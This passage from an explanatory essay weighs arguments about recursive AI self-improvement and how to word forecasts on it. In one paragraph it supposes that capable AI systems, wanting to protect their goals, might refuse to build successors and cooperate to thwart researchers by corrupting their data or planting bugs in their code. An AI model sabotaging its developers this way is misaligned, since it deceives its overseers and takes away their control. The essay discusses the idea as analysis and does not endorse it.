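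Bentley argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. Even if current systems can't do this, showing that it's impossible would require a reason why no system ever could. Better hardware also isn't strictly necessary, since more efficient software on the same chips would be an improvement. Bentley's best reply is probably that he was denying only that AI could do all this without human expertise and infrastructure, but that is a much narrower claim than saying AI can't help build its successors.

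### Editing weights and training successors

Another sceptical argument is that deep learning has made recursive self-improvement irrelevant. Yudkowsky's early idea was a program that inspects and rewrites its own code. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, quotes his 2008 phrase, "rewriting your own source code in RAM". But training, not a programmer, produces a neural network's billions of weights, and they are very hard to interpret, so a model can't easily find and correct a flaw in its own reasoning. Training a new model instead takes a great deal of time and money.

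These are good reasons to doubt one method, direct self-editing, and that an AI system could transform itself within hours. They don't rule out AI systems that train better successors. A network's weights resemble a compiled program, and the closest equivalent of its source code is the training code, architecture and data. A model can read and change all of these, as the agents in autoresearch already do with training code.

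The sceptic's best response is that self-improvement could be possible without being relevant. A system that can understand and redesign its own weights might arrive only after AI had already transformed the world by other means. Improvements to training code might also be small and expensive. Both points could be true, but they concern when self-improvement happens and how fast. Lermen considers automated AI research importantly different from the original idea, with different consequences, so evidence against self-editing shouldn't automatically count against automated research.

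The essay *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* draws the opposite conclusion from the same method. It says an MIT study suggests that AI models could work directly on neural networks' weights. It predicts that frontier models "will eventually reach into the machinery of intelligence itself" and start recursive self-improvement without human involvement. It relies mainly on the "Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat handcrafted ones.

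The best defence of "The Bitter Lesson" is its strong record, from chess to language models. But that record doesn't favour editing a network's weights directly over ordinary training, because ordinary training also exploits more computing power and might remain cheaper. Even if a study shows that a model can make a useful edit, someone still has to show that one gain leads to the next.

### Would a capable AI want to improve itself?

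Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an improved AI could threaten the original for the same reasons that a very capable AI could threaten people. His argument is about motive, and he explicitly does not claim that self-improvement would be "technically impossible, or even difficult".

Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal into them. It builds a more capable successor, which discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The two systems compete for metal, and the successor is likely to win. Giving both the same reward formula doesn't solve the problem, because an AI can learn to value something that merely accompanied reward during training. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. When the researchers later supplied twice as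 many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

His prediction depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities. He expects them to gain the ability to recognise this danger first, then to improve themselves, and last to pass on their goals reliably. An AI at roughly human level would then refuse to build a better one until it could reliably pass on its goals. Progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

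Salib predicts what AI systems would choose if self-improvement were possible, so his argument doesn't support the claim that it is impossible or any claim about RLAIF. The cause he proposes would affect many methods, since almost any way of building a successor could give it different goals. It would not affect systems that lack goals of their own. Salib accepts that people might use tool-like AI systems to improve AI, and he regards this as a serious danger, but he doesn't count it as self-improvement. It could count under the broader definition, which requires only that AI help.

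People may also decide for themselves whether to start recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses how one party should decide when another faces the same choice. A company worried about a competitor might go ahead whatever its model would prefer. Salib's best reply is that capable AI systems might cooperate to prevent this, for example by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. Claude models already help to train their successors, but this is only weak evidence against Salib's prediction, which is about more independent systems.

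### "It could work with changes"

People who defend a failed method often reply that it could work with changes. They may be right, but unless they specify the changes, no result can prove them wrong. For example, a developer might base 90 per cent of a model's reward on an AI judge and 10 per cent on program tests, then reduce the judge's share a little in each experiment. No single step looks like a new method, but by the end the judge has no influence and RLAIF has become RLVR. Success with that version wouldn't show that training on a model's own judgement works.

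Changing a method makes it a new one if the change alters the feature that the original claim was about. For a closed loop, that feature is the source of the examples and judgements. A larger model, a longer run or a better-worded instruction to the judge doesn't change that source, so success with any of these would refute the claim that closed loops stall. Adding a proof checker changes the source of the judgements, so it makes the loop a new method.

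Using a separate model as the judge also formally opens the loop, but it may not remove the cause of the stall. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models on predicting simple sequences and compared the part of their behaviour that no mixture of the candidate programs could explain. This part was more similar between models from the same family (a correlation of 0.47) than between models from different families (0.29), a finding they describe as exploratory. It suggests that a judge from the same family could share many of the trained model's errors, in which case the earlier failures would still be relevant.

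Hyperagents are a clear case of changing a method to remove a cause of its failure. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored close to zero outside programming unless people adjusted it by hand. A system that gets better at programming also gets better at changing its own code, which isn't true of a system that gets better at reviewing scientific papers. People had also written the mechanism that guided the changes, and the system couldn't edit it. Researchers at Meta and several universities then built hyperagents, which can edit that mechanism too. On a test of predicting which papers a conference would accept, the system's score rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established baseline. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

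That result refutes any prediction that no system of this general kind could work, but it doesn't show that the original system worked outside programming. Sceptics, too, can change their claims after seeing a result. For instance, they might predict that self-training will stall and then, when a version with program tests succeeds, object that it was never really self-improvement.

Allowing unspecified changes also makes a claim much easier to satisfy. In the worked example, after five closed loops have failed, a new method with an outside check has a 13 per cent chance of working, while the chance that at least one of five such methods works is 43 per cent. Someone who first claims that a particular modification will work, and later claims only that at least one of five will, has switched to a claim more than three times as likely to be true.

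### How to word a forecast

A forecaster can prevent these shifts by fixing the terms before anyone knows the result. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks it 60 per cent likely that AI will be able to build its own successor without human help before 2029. His forecast doesn't specify a method, so success by any method would count.

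The claim, as reported, also leaves several points open. A system might be able to create a successor but not be allowed to. The successor might be no better than its parent, and a single successor might be enough to meet the claim. People might still supply the chips and electricity. The article then describes a much stronger outcome, a loop in which the improvements grow with each round.

A precise question needs to specify:

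- **The method:** where the examples and judgements come from, and what outside help the developers may use.
- **The human role:** which decisions people may make. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from the real thing, and *Iron Makes Iron* objects that the public debate confuses the long-standing use of AI to improve AI with handing AI control over its successors.
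- **The meaning of "better":** a measure that the system can't alter. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain points out that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", so later generations could be very different from earlier ones.
- **The number of rounds:** more than one, since high scores often fail to predict whether an agent will keep improving over several generations, as The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision* reports.

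One possible wording is "By 31 December 2028, will an AI system have used RLAIF to produce a chain of at least three successors, each able to improve the same starting model further than its parent could on the same budget? The newest model must be the only judge, with no new human labels, stronger models or program checks." Independent researchers would run the comparison.

The forecaster should then answer the same question with "by any method" in place of the description of RLAIF. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because RLAIF is one of the possible methods. If the two are equal, the forecaster is giving no chance to RLAIF failing and another method working.

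Forecasters can also estimate how likely recursive self-improvement by any method would be if RLAIF had already failed. Those who would lower their estimate only from 60 to 58 per cent think the cause of the failure would be mostly specific to RLAIF. Those who would lower it to 20 per cent think other methods probably share the cause, and they should be able to name it.
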